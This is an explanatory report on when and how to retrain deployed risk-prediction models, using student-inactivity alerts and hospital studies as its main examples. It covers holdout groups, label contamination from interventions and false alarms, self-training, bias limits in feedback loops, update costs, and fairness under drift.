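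Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the total cost of using a holdout group can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where *N* is the number of people. The cost of never updating, or of retraining on everyone, grows at least in proportion to *N*. If the number of people increases eightfold, the cost can therefore increase about fourfold with a holdout group, compared with at least eightfold with the other two methods. The proof assumes that the underlying risk keeps drifting and that more accurate scores lead to better outcomes. The Wisconsin study leaves the second assumption in doubt for schools.

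Withholding alerts may seem unfair to the students in the holdout group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that without such a group everyone gets less accurate risk scores, and that the practice is easier to justify when the outcome is less serious. It is also easier to justify when nobody knows whether the alerts help, because comparing the holdout group with other students would show whether they do. A university could draw a new group each term so that no student goes without alerts for a whole degree.

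Staff might also learn which behaviour triggers an alert and start to help students in the holdout group who show it. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* looked for this in hospitals. The alerts' effect did not weaken significantly over time or as clinicians saw more alerts, though such tests can miss modest changes. A university could reduce the risk by assigning whole tutor groups to the holdout, but it would then need more students for the same precision.

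### Randomising or recording the support

A university could instead show every score and randomise only the extra support. If it phones 80 of every 100 flagged students, chosen by lottery, it can learn from the other 20 what happens without a call. In training, each of these 20 counts five times, so that flagged students keep their proper share of the data. Comparing the two groups also measures how well the calls work. But tutors who can see the scores may still help the 20 in other ways, and those students' outcomes would then understate the risk without support.

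Repeating such a trial for every update would be expensive. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) gives conditions under which data from one earlier trial can estimate or bound the effect of deploying a new model. This could help a university decide whether to adopt an update, but the labels used to train the update would still be contaminated.

Another approach is to record the support and include it as a feature. The model can then estimate each student's risk as if they had received none. This requires complete records, which Wisconsin lacked. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state ran its system from 2012 to 2023 without systematically collecting data on the help schools gave in response.

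Even complete records are not enough if tutors act on information that the model lacks. In the example of the 100 students, the failure rate is 40% for both phoned and unphoned students, so the model would learn that phone calls have no effect. Vaid and colleagues tested a feature that marked patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction. The retrained models relied on it too heavily and performed worse on later patients.

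### Dropping the students who passed

If records of support are missing, an analyst might remove every student who had an alert and then passed, because the alert could have caused the pass. Colacci and colleagues tested this approach with CHARTwatch by removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, and concluded that it may reduce contamination. But if a model has to produce calibrated probabilities, removing these cases can do far more harm than the contamination.

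In the Moodle data, one model raised about 24,600 alerts at a threshold of 30%. About 13,900 were followed by inactivity and 10,700 were not. None of these labels is contaminated, but removing the 10,700 cases in which the student stayed active would still distort the overall rate of inactivity, raising it from 38% to 48%.

The error is much larger among the flagged students. Their true rate of inactivity is 57%, but after the removal it is 100%, because only inactive students remain. If alerts had prevented a tenth of these cases and the analyst had removed nobody, the rate would have been 51%. An odds correction cannot repair the filtered data, because no finite factor turns a risk of 100% back into 57%. The AUC might hardly change, because the students with high scores would still rank above the rest. A test that measured only AUC could therefore make this filtering look successful.

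Removing all flagged students from the training data, whatever their outcome, lowers its overall rate of inactivity to 19%. The remaining labels are accurate for students with low scores, but the model has no data on students like those it flagged. It can only extrapolate to that group, which is the one the service most needs to identify.

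## When does retraining reinforce a model's own mistakes?

Retraining reinforces a model's mistakes when its wrong predictions influence the labels used for the next update. The new model then learns those mistakes, and checking it against the same records does not reveal them. The risk is greatest when staff follow the predictions closely and few labels come from people who have not seen the predictions. Most of the evidence comes from hospital records and images, not students, and the researchers simulated the feedback.

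### From false alarm to false label

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, define error amplification as the decline of a model after updates on data that its own predictions have corrupted. They assume that only false alarms can change a label. The recorded label is then:

- 1 if the true outcome is 1
- 1 with probability *p* if the true outcome is 0 but the model raised an alert
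- 0 in all other cases.

The value of *p* depends on how often people accept a wrong alert. The definition excludes correct alerts that avert an outcome, because these alerts cause contamination by intervention instead.

Suppose advisers see a model's alerts before recording which students are at risk. Of 1,000 students, 200 truly are. The model flags 140 of them, and the advisers notice the other 60 unaided. The model also wrongly flags 10% of the remaining 800. If advisers record all 80 of these false alarms as at risk, the recorded rate rises from 20% to 28%. A new model calibrated to the records will then predict 28% on average, 8 points too high. If advisers record only half of the false alarms as at risk, the recorded rate is 24%.

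The error can grow with each update. Suppose every new class resembles the first and each model reproduces the latest records exactly. If the university sets the alert threshold so that the model also flags 10% of the students who would be classed as safe under those records, the recorded rate reaches 35% in the second term and 42% in the third, while the true rate stays at 20%.

Meanwhile, the model appears to be excellent because the records confirm all of its first 220 alerts, although only 140 (64%) were right. A calibration check can also mislead. If the original model correctly predicted 20% on average, its probabilities will look too low against the recorded 28%, and recalibrating them to match would make them too high.

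*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes the same pattern in theory. When people use predictions widely and follow them closely, the differences between predictions and recorded outcomes can shrink towards zero because the data increasingly contain the predictions.

### Twenty years of intensive-care records

If a model wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die, doctors may switch to palliative care, which relieves suffering without treating the illness. The patient may then die because of the prediction, and the record will correctly show a death.

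Adam and colleagues simulated this with about 31,000 records from a Boston hospital. They trained models on data from 1996 to 1998 to predict death within 48 hours, then updated them every year and tested them on the next year's patients, from 1999 to 2019. No doctor saw these predictions. In most of the experiments, the researchers relabelled every false alarm as a death. This worst case sets *p* to 1, as if the model made every decision alone.

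The choice of alert threshold had a large effect. Many developers choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which here gave a false-positive rate of 0.19, meaning that the model flagged 19% of the patients who would have survived. The researchers instead chose the threshold with the fewest false positives among those with an acceptable score. This reduced the rate to 0.09 and, on average, gave a higher AUC after 2002.

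*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 10% of the patients in these records died. With that death rate and *p* = 1, a false-positive rate of 0.19 adds false recorded deaths for another 17% of patients in the first year, so false deaths outnumber real ones. A false-positive rate of 0.09 adds them for 8% of patients.

Larger networks deteriorated more when many labels were false. At an initial false-positive rate of 0.2, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a logistic regression, but at 0.1 model size made no clear difference. Without corrupted labels, the large network outperformed the logistic regression once it had enough data. The flexibility that helped it learn real patterns also let it fit the false labels. Two standard ways of limiting flexibility substantially reduced the damage: dropout,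 which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights.

Correcting labels afterwards worked better than raising the threshold. The researchers compared two models. One had a false-positive rate of 0.2, and half of its false labels were then corrected at random. The other had a higher threshold, which gave it a false-positive rate of 0.1. Both started with about the same number of false labels, but the first deteriorated less. A higher threshold removes only the model's least confident false alarms, while random correction also removes some of its most confident ones.

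Software could not do this correction reliably. The researchers tested three automatic methods for finding the false labels, and on a set of credit records none did better than chance. They also tried a formula that assumes every negative case has the same chance α of a false label:

recorded risk = α + (1 − α) × true risk.

With α = 0.1, a true risk of 20% becomes 28%, as in the adviser example. Building this formula into training made the models more stable. But only students above the alert threshold can receive false labels, so the formula is wrong for everyone else. It would reduce the estimate to zero for a student with a 5% risk and no alert.

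### When a model is better left alone

The 2020 study shows that updating a model on false labels can be worse than not updating it. With accurate labels, a random forest updated every year outperformed one not updated after 1997. When false alarms corrupted the labels, the old model did better.

This damage may not show up in the AUC. When a logistic regression that predicted patients' risk was updated repeatedly, its AUC stayed level while its false-positive rate kept rising. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but it rated more and more of them as high risk, and its calibration worsened.

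A short training window makes the problem worse because it discards the labels from before the model's launch. In the adviser example, combining 1,000 older students with the new 1,000 would give a recorded rate of 24% instead of 28%. Adam and colleagues found that refitting on only the past year was among the worst ways to update, although earlier research on the same hospital had found it the best way to adapt to new record-keeping software. In the later experiments, updating more often did more harm when the model used a sliding window, but not when it kept all its data. A university that shortens its window to follow fast drift therefore needs to be more certain that its new labels are sound.

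False alarms also increased much more slowly in simulations where doctors accepted only some of the predictions. But the researchers chose these levels of trust and did not measure how often real staff accept a wrong prediction, so a university could not take its own *p* from these studies.

### Which student labels can an alert change?

The table rates some common labels by how easily a false alarm could change them. The ratings are judgements based on how each label arises, not measurements.

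| Label | How a false alarm could change it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's "at risk" flag | The adviser sees the score and agrees with it | High |
| Teacher's rating of engagement | The score lowers the teacher's expectations | High if the teacher sees the score |
| Withdrawal from a course | An adviser persuades a student to leave who would have passed | Medium |
| Stress report after an alert | The alert suggests the answer | Medium |
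| Exam mark | The alert discourages the student | Low, especially with anonymous marking |
| Login in the following week | The alert discourages the student | Low |

The Moodle models predict inactivity and Pythia predicts failed courses, so error amplification is probably a smaller danger for them than contamination by intervention. Coursework grades are more vulnerable to error amplification than exam marks if the tutor who does the marking also sees the model's scores. The danger is also greater if a university replaces a slow outcome, such as the final result, with a faster one, such as an adviser's opinion. This shortens the label delay but gives the model's predictions more influence over its labels.

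### Students who never answer

Missing labels can distort a model even if every recorded label is right. Suppose 300 of 1,000 students are stressed, and 40% of the stressed students answer a survey but 80% of the others do. The university receives 680 answers, 120 of which report stress. A model trained on them predicts a stress rate of 18% instead of 30%, and more weeks of data at the same response rates would not correct the error.

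If whether a student answers the survey depends only on features that the model uses, such as enrolment status, the survey causes only a covariate shift, and the model can still estimate each student's risk correctly. The model can't estimate those risks correctly if answering depends on stress itself.

This error need not grow if the same kinds of students stay silent every week, but it can grow if the model decides whom to ask. Suppose a service asked students to confirm their stress, as in the Apple Watch trial, but prompted only those with a predicted risk above 20% and retrained its model on the answers. A group with a true risk of 30% but a predicted risk of 10% would never receive a prompt. If the software recorded the missing answers as "not stressed", the missed cases would become false labels, as false alarms do in the hospital simulation, and the group's predicted risk would fall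 towards zero in the next model.

Leaving these students out of the training data would stop the decline, but the data would still contain no evidence that 10% is wrong. The service could instead prompt a random 5% of the students below the threshold and count each of their answers 20 times in training. This would correct the bias from using the model to select whom to prompt, but not the bias from students who refuse to answer.

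### Training on the model's own guesses

A model can also fill in missing labels with its own predictions, a method called self-training. This method is tempting in the middle of a term, when exam results are months away.

The simplest version turns each prediction into a yes-or-no label, known as a pseudo-label. If a student has a 30% predicted risk of failing, the software labels the student as passing because that is the likelier outcome. With the gradient update described earlier, each such label moves the predicted risk closer to zero, even though there is no new information about the student. In the same way, a risk of 70% moves towards 100%.

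If the software instead draws the label at random, with a 30% chance of a fail, the updates cancel out on average and the prediction stays near 30%. This keeps the original probabilities roughly the same, so it cannot correct any errors in them. Neither labelling method can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

Self-training can still help when labels are scarce and conditions are stable. Doak, Smith and Ingram (2020) found in *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* that self-updating models usually outperformed fixed ones. In a test of ship detection in satellite images, self-training raised accuracy by about 10% when only 5 to 10% of the images had labels, but the advantage disappeared as the number of labels increased. Unlabelled images can help because they show which cases resemble one another, so the model can apply a few known labels to similar cases.

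The result depends heavily on the initial labels. In one simulation by Doak and colleagues with 20 labelled points, an unrepresentative choice of points lowered performance by about 15%. They warn that a second model meant to correct the pseudo-labels may make the same mistakes as the first and so find nothing to correct. They did not test concept drift.

Predictions can also improve carelessly recorded labels. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) derives the best way to combine a model's predictions with the original noisy labels under specific statistical assumptions. A prediction draws on many similar cases, so it can average out random errors, but not errors that advisers copied from the model.

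Drift removes much of this advantage. *ADAPT* (2025) explains that drift makes predictions less reliable, so more pseudo-labels are wrong and training reinforces the errors. In research on detecting malware, which changes constantly, this is known as "self-poisoning". *LFreeDA* (2025) avoids repeated self-training by periodically training a new model from scratch on the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data. Pseudo-labels were also wrong more often when sensor data was noisy, in an example from *Beyond Clean Data* (2026) that included human activity recognition.

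*E-Waste-Bench* (2026) compares human and model-made labels on about 7,800 photographs of computer hardware. Adding the photographs with human labels raised a classifier's accuracy from 64.1% to 68.9%. Adding the same photographs with model-made labels lowered it from 64.1% to 62.6%, so the difference came from the quality of the labels. The human labellers had seen the model's suggestions, so their labels may also have contained some of its errors.

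Damage from repeated self-training may take several rounds to appear. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) retrained an image classifier for 25 rounds on pseudo-labels deliberately made more extreme. Accuracy peaked early and then fell, and in many runs calibration failed later. Zhang also retrained a language model repeatedly on its own text. Its perplexity on real text, a measure of prediction error, improved from 30.9 to 23.0 in two rounds but reached 208 by the tenth. When 10% of the training text was real, perplexity ended at 29.7.

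### When does the bias stop growing?

A steady supply of independent labels can limit the growth of bias. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a system that adds *m* human labels and *k* model-made labels in each round, then retrains on all the data collected so far. They measured bias in a chosen statistic, which for a student model could be the share of students labelled as failing.

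The condition, called consistent calibration, requires that the labels a training method's models produce differ from the training labels by at most a small error δ in that statistic, on average. This must hold for any training labels, as long as the inputs have the same distribution. A model with calibrated probabilities can still produce labels that fail the condition. If it correctly gives a group of students a 30% risk but labels them all as passing, its labels understate the failure rate by 30 points. Labels drawn at random from the probabilities would meet the condition.

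The limit follows from a balance between the two sources. Suppose the training labels overstate the failure rate by *b*. The model's labels then overstate it by at most *b* + δ, while new human labels have no error. The mixture of new labels overstates the rate by k(b + δ)/(m + k), which equals *b* when b = kδ/m. At that point the bias stops growing, and the model's labels are off by

b + δ = δ(m + k)/m.

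If δ is 2 percentage points and 20 of every 100 new labels come from people, the bias cannot exceed 10 points. The limit falls to 4 points if 50 of every 100 come from people, and there is no limit if none do.

Taori and Hashimoto used a set of images, half of which showed dogs, to test whether retraining reinforces a model's own mistakes. After 90 rounds in which models supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy improved by 1.6% because the training set had grown tenfold.

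The condition failed in a test on photographs of people doing everyday activities. In the activities selected, about 70% of the people were labelled as women, but the first model already predicted women 90% of the time. With δ at 20 points and 80% of new labels made by the model, the formula allows a bias of 100 points, so it sets no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the model predicted women 97% of the time, and the figure reached 95% even when humans made half of the new labels.

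The proof assumes that there is no covariate shift or concept drift and that the human labels are independent of the model. A university could violate any of these assumptions. For example, if an adviser flags a student after seeing the model's alert, that flag would not be an independent label, even though a person entered it.

Students may also change their behaviour to suit the model. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, analysed a college that retrains its admissions model each year while applicants improve whatever raises their scores. Under their assumptions, the model accepts a growing share of applicants every year. In simulations with 100 human labels for every 2,000 model-made ones, the share tended towards 100%. Drawing the model-made labels at random from the predicted probabilities stabilised the share. Students who learned that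 a risk model counts clicks could start a similar process by clicking more.

### Labels from people who have not seen the score

The most direct protection is to collect some labels before the model can influence them. Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions on a random sample of patients, both before and immediately after they see the prediction. A university could do the same with advisers. The difference between the two opinions would show how much the prediction changes advisers' judgement, and the earlier opinion could serve as the training label.

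A small audit can also correct the recorded rate. In the adviser example, 80 of the 280 students recorded as at risk were false alarms. Suppose other advisers, who have not seen the scores, accurately reassess a random 100 of the 280. They would expect to reject about 29, which implies that about 200 of the 280 are truly at risk, with a standard error of about 10 students, or one percentage point of the class. Correcting only the rejected labels would leave about 50 false ones in the training data, so the university would also need to give the audited students more weight in training or reassess everyone on the list.

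The second group of advisers will make mistakes too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes having an expert review some of the audited cases and using those decisions to correct the rest. In its experiments, this reduced the error of statistical estimates by 10 to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, when the other labels were informative. The method was tested on estimates from automatically labelled data, not on retrained risk models.

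A university that suspects a particular error should concentrate its checks there. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained an image classifier on labels that depended on its own predictions. Its average final accuracy on the affected class, measured against the true labels, was between 23% and 50%, depending on how long the bias lasted. The training loss rose briefly and then fell, as it would in successful training. In separate tests with known errors, true examples chosen to expose the error corrected it better than the same number of general examples. However, the researchers had to know what to look for, and they offer no general way to find unknown errors.

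Continuing to add reliable labels matters more than cleaning the data once. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) found that keeping a fixed share of real labels in every round reduces the damage from repeated model-made labels, and that accumulating data instead of replacing it can prevent the damage under certain conditions. A university can keep adding reliable labels only if it knows where each label came from. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends recording the source of every label and including AI-labelled cases in random audits. For student records, that would mean storing who entered each label, when, and whether they had already seen the model's score.

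## How should an update be chosen and tested, and whom can it harm?

Once a university has labels that it trusts, it can keep the current model, recalibrate it or refit it at each review. A change is worthwhile only if the gain outweighs the work of checking the update and the disruption for staff. A better average score is not enough to justify an update, because the update can still make predictions worse for particular students.

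### Is the update worth its cost?

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, weigh the drawbacks of retraining against those of keeping an outdated model. Both must be measured in the same unit, such as wrong predictions. In their example, training takes five seconds, and the person who runs the system decides that this is as bad as 150 misclassified cases.

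The cost of keeping a model depends on which cases it has to predict now. The method looks at the model's errors on a batch of labelled cases, *D*, and gives more weight to errors on cases that resemble the current ones:

S(D) = Σ_q (1/|D|) Σ_(x, y) similarity(q, x) × error(x, y).

Here *q* runs over the current cases and (x, y) over the labelled ones. The penalty for keeping the model is S for the latest batch minus S for the batch it was trained on. The subtraction removes errors the model made from the start, which newer data would probably not fix. Suppose a model now makes wrong predictions for students with few clicks because recordings have become downloadable. If nearly all current students click often, the penalty is small even though the drift is real.

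The simplest version of the algorithm retrains when this cost reaches a threshold, set to the value that would have given the lowest total cost on past data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested it with random forests on three real data streams. The table gives accuracy, with the number of retrainings in brackets, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

| Data | Never retrain | Cost-aware threshold | ADWIN | Lowest cost in hindsight |
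|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 0.64 (0) | 0.68 (2) | 0.72 (20) | 0.71 (2) |
| Flight delays | 0.54 (0) | 0.60 (28) | 0.62 (24) | 0.62 (25) |
| Forest cover | 0.53 (0) | 0.66 (17) | 0.80 (43) | 0.76 (19) |

The total cost of the cost-aware method was 6 to 26% above the lowest possible cost, compared with 74 to 286% for retraining whenever ADWIN detected drift. But ADWIN does not account for retraining costs, so it was bound to do badly on this measure when those costs were high. The paper's abstract also states that the cost-aware method was more accurate than the drift detectors. That was true where retraining costs were low, but ADWIN was more accurate on average in each of the three streams.

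Refitting a logistic regression takes seconds, so the main burdens of an update for a university are staff time and disruption. The university would also need a different measure of error, because the method counts only misclassified cases. With a cutoff of 50%, predicting a 30% risk for students whose true risk is 45% produces no more misclassifications than predicting 45%. Log loss would penalise that error. Both measures require recent outcomes, so the method cannot guide mid-term updates of a model that predicts exam failure.

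### Steady performance and good performance

A tutor who has learned to phone students at 40% needs that figure to mean the same thing next month. Rahman and Tabassum therefore track the AUC and the expected calibration error together and measure how much they fluctuate. Their volatility score is the average, from one year to the next, of

|change in AUC| + |change in calibration error|.

The study used 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018, about 20% of which ended in default. It fitted boosted decision trees to the loans from before 2010 and compared ways of updating the model over the next nine years. A recalibration cost 1 unit and a refit cost 5.

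Their selective policies left the model unchanged while the inputs changed little. After a moderate change, the policies recalibrated the model if its calibration error was high. After a large change, they refitted the model, and also recalibrated it if the AUC or the calibration was poor.

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
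| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Refit every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Selective, cheaper | 0.641 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 11 |
| Selective, preferred | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Refitting every year gave the best ranking and calibration. The preferred selective policy had the lowest volatility and cost 73% less. It required one refit and two recalibrations in nine years. Recalibrating every year lowered the average calibration error but made it fluctuate more, probably because each correction was fitted to the previous year's peculiarities.

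Volatility is a poor target by itself because it penalises improvements as much as declines, and a model that is equally bad every year has a volatility of zero. Rahman and Tabassum preferred one of the two selective policies for its lower volatility, although the other needed fewer resources and had the same AUC and better calibration. When only declines were counted, refitting every year had the better score, at 0.014 against 0.017.

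The differences in volatility are also uncertain, because the 95% intervals overlap almost entirely (0.026 to 0.069 for the preferred policy and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly refitting). The researchers chose the policy's thresholds using the same nine years on which they compared it with the others. They also assumed that a lender would know each year's defaults by the end of that year, which ignores the label delay.

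### Equally accurate, but about different students

Two models can have the same accuracy and flag different students. Suppose 20 of 100 students will go inactive. The old and new models each flag 20 students, 12 of them correctly, so both are 84% accurate. Only 14 students are on both lists, and nine of them will go inactive. Each model also flags six students whom the other does not, and three of each six will go inactive. The update therefore removes the alert for three students who needed it and adds alerts for three others who also needed one.

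At a fixed threshold, an intercept shift can only add alerts or only remove them, and it leaves a list of the fifty highest-ranked students unchanged. A refit can add alerts for some students while removing them for others, which is another reason to prefer the smallest update that corrects the error.

Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* that a retrained model can make new errors even without new data. They trained pairs of logistic regressions on the same 6,000 credit records and varied only the random starting weights and the order of the records. The models were 70.5% accurate on average, but the second model in a pair got 5.5% of the cases wrong that the first had got right. Over repeated pairs, these new errors fell on about 800 different cases, two-fifths of the test set.

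A logistic regression usually has a single best solution, so running the fit until it converges should remove most of this variation. Random forests and neural networks depend more on chance, so averaging many fits would help.

New data can do more damage if some of the labels are wrong. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues trained a model to read characters from 4,960 correctly labelled images, then retrained it on 24,800 images in which a quarter of the labels for lookalikes, such as the digit 0 and the letter o, were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. If advisers mislabel one group of students, an update could similarly make the model less accurate for that group while average accuracy improves.

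One remedy is to penalise new errors during training by minimising

loss on all cases + λ × loss on cases that the old model got right.

In a test with mislabelled photographs, this penalty reduced the number of new errors, but accuracy often remained below average for the categories with false labels.

The approach suits risk predictions less well than image recognition. If a student with a 30% risk goes inactive, the prediction was not necessarily wrong, so a count of new errors partly measures luck. A good update should also disagree with the old model after concept drift. The count is therefore more useful for finding cases for staff to review than as a training target.

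### Retraining on children's glucose records

The most detailed comparison of how different updates affect individuals comes from medicine. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) used about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Its logistic regression predicted which weeks would include more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours.

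They split each of four datasets into six batches by the date each child's records began, so no child was in two batches. They then compared no retraining with retraining on the latest batch, on all past data, and on a random subset of past data the size of an average batch.

They measured arbitrariness by refitting each model on random resamples of its training data and checking how often the refitted models disagreed about a child. If a share *q* of the models flags a child, two models picked at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². They counted a child's predictions as unstable if this probability fell below 0.75, which happens when between 15% and 85% of the models flag the child.

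The table gives the main results. The last four columns show the difference between two groups in the share of high-risk weeks that the model flagged.

| Training data | AUC | Arbitrariness | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by carer's education | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, never updated | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
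| Random subset | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Retraining on the latest batch hardly improved on leaving the model alone. The random subset was about the same size and did much better, so the amount of data cannot be the main reason for the small gain. An average batch contained only about 20 children, whereas the subset drew on many more. At a university, 100 weekly records from 100 students should likewise be more useful than 100 records from ten.

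Bilionis and colleagues found that training on the latest batch widened the gaps between age, education and income groups, compared with using all past data, but produced the smallest gap of all between boys and girls. Their figures therefore only partly support their conclusion that training on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups.

From one update to the next, 0 to 7% of predictions flipped between high and low risk. Among children from lower-income households, 5.4% had more than a fifth of their predictions flip, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households. If the two groups were equally large, the difference would be four or five children, which is weak evidence of a real disparity. Counting flips also misses large changes in predicted risk that don't cross the cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, a rise from 10% to 45% would not count as a flip, even though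 a rise from 49% to 51% would.

The researchers also tested a rule that withheld predictions for children unlike those in the training data. It generally improved performance on the remaining cases but withheld predictions more often for children in lower-income households. At Pythia, such a rule might exclude many first-year students, who have no earlier university grades.

### Groups that drift differently

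Models used in education can also become less fair over time. Deho, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When the Past != The Future*, found that the unfairness of learning analytics models grew in proportion to the drift in their data. Changes in the features mattered more than changes in the outcome rate.

Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2024), in *Is it Still Fair?*, found no simple relation between drift and fairness. Their five datasets included Moodle records from two courses at an Australian university, where models predicted who would pass and the researchers compared students by citizenship. In one course, the two groups' features drifted apart more by 2020 than before the pandemic (0.20 against 0.15 on the study's scale), yet one model's gap in error rates was smaller in 2020 (0.05 against 0.07). In the other course, the model that had been least fair by one measure became the fairest in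 2020. None of the 22 models designed to be fair stayed both fair and accurate across all the datasets and measures.

That study assumed that the relation between features and outcomes had stayed the same. Concept drift that affected one group more than the other could explain why drift in the features, or covariate shift, predicted unfairness so poorly. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When the Past Misleads*, measured both kinds of change in records of 1.3 million students at 23 US community colleges. Their models predicted whether first-year students would return the next autumn. The AUC gap between groups was larger where the groups differed more in concept drift, but was unrelated to differences in covariate shift.

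In simulations by Yao and colleagues, when the relation between features and outcome changed for only one group, adding older training data made predictions worse for that group and better for the other, because the shared model moved towards the group that had not changed. In the real data, older records helped at some colleges, made little difference at others, and helped at first but then did harm at the rest. No group of students was consistently worst off.

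The amount of drift therefore doesn't show whether an update is fair, and staff need to test each candidate on each group. The right test depends on how they use the scores. A calibrated model flags a larger share of a group whose true risk is higher, so a gap in alert rates is not necessarily an error. An AUC gap means the model ranks students better within one group than within another, which could happen even if its probabilities were calibrated for both. For a service that acts on probabilities, the basic check is whether predicted and observed rates match within each group.

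### When tutors cannot tell what changed

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for when users cannot tell how or why an update has changed a model's output. People learn from experience when to rely on a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites a 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the performance of people working with a model until they adjusted to the new version.

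The paper considers several remedies. Developers could publish a short "update card" with each new version, but this becomes impractical if updates are frequent, and the card's general statistics would not explain an individual case. Software could explain why two versions treat the same case differently, though for complex models such explanations are only approximate. Developers could also limit how much a new version differs from the old one, with some loss of performance. Until better methods exist, Hatherley suggests that interpretable models may often be the best choice for important decisions. The paper's argument is philosophical, with mostly medical examples, and it does not test the remedies.

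A university can separate the effect of an update from a change in a student's behaviour by rescoring last week's features with the new model. Suppose the old model gave a student 35% last week and the new one gives 52% this week. If the new model gives 45% for last week's features, the update accounts for 10 points of the rise and the student's recent behaviour for 7. For a logistic regression, the software can also list exactly how much each changed weight contributed to the difference in log-odds. A tutor would then know how the score changed, but not why the new data led to different weights.

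### An illustration: one 15-week term

The following schedule applies these findings to an invented service that predicts whether a student will be inactive the next week. The schedule is not an established standard, and a real service would have to choose its own limits.

Suppose 2,000 students are active each week. About 30% of them go inactive the next week, and enough others return to keep the total steady. The model makes predictions at the end of every week from week 1 to week 14. A random 200 students form a holdout group whose scores staff do not see, and the university fits and tests candidate updates only on this group.

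| End of week | Outcomes available | Fit the candidate on predictions from | Test it on predictions from | Rounds left to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600, from weeks 2–4 | Weeks 1–2 (400) | Week 3 (200) | 11 |
| 8 | 1,400, from weeks 2–8 | Weeks 1–4 (800) | Weeks 5–7 (600) | 7 |
| 12 | 2,200, from weeks 2–12 | Weeks 1–7 (1,400) | Weeks 8–11 (800) | 3 |

Suppose that by week 4 the model has predicted an average risk of 24%, or 144 cases of inactivity in the holdout group, but 180 occurred. The standard error is about 10, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. By the approximation used earlier for small samples, refitting 23 parameters on 400 outcomes would add about 0.029 to the log loss, whereas the wrong average adds only about 0.009. Shifting the intercept would correct the average and add only about 0.001, so it is the only update worth testing.

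That test is weak. If every student had the same risk, the shift would improve the log loss on the 200 test cases by 0.009 on average, with a standard error of 0.010. The test can reveal a large mistake but cannot confirm the benefit. The true uncertainty is probably greater because the same students appear every week.

At any review, the university blocks a candidate if:

- its log loss on the test rounds is higher than the current model's
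- its AUC is more than 0.02 lower
- its average error for any group of students is more than 5 percentage points larger
- more than 5% of students gain or lose an alert and staff cannot explain why
- a holiday, a platform fault or a change in record-keeping has distorted the data.

The group check will miss many errors. If 15% of the holdout group study part-time, the week-8 test includes only 90 of their outcomes, and their observed rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Records from earlier terms could help if the course has not changed much.

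By week 8, the university can also test a refit that shrinks the new weights towards the current ones. It should compare only a few candidates, because the best of many candidates scored on the same test data will look better than it is. Before releasing an update, staff run the current and new models on the current students and review the cases of those who would lose an alert. Students who already receive support keep it, whatever their new score.

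In week 12, an update can improve only three more rounds of predictions. Suppose checking and explaining an update is as much of a burden as 60 needless phone calls, and the update would prevent harm equal to ten such calls a week. Its total benefit would equal 110 calls if made in week 4 and 70 in week 8, but only 30 in week 12. The university therefore keeps the current model in week 12 and saves the candidate for testing next term. If weeks 13 to 15 are exam weeks, it has another reason to wait, because tests on ordinary weeks may not show how the candidate would perform during exams.

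After each update, the old version continues to score the holdout students in the background. For an update made in week 4, two new rounds of outcomes are available by week 6. If the new version's total log loss over those rounds is higher than the old version's, the service switches back to the old one. With the numbers above, this rule would wrongly reverse a good intercept shift about one time in ten. If staff find a software error in the new version, they restore the old one immediately. If the platform is sending faulty data, both versions will be wrong, and the service should suspend its alerts until someone repairs the feed.
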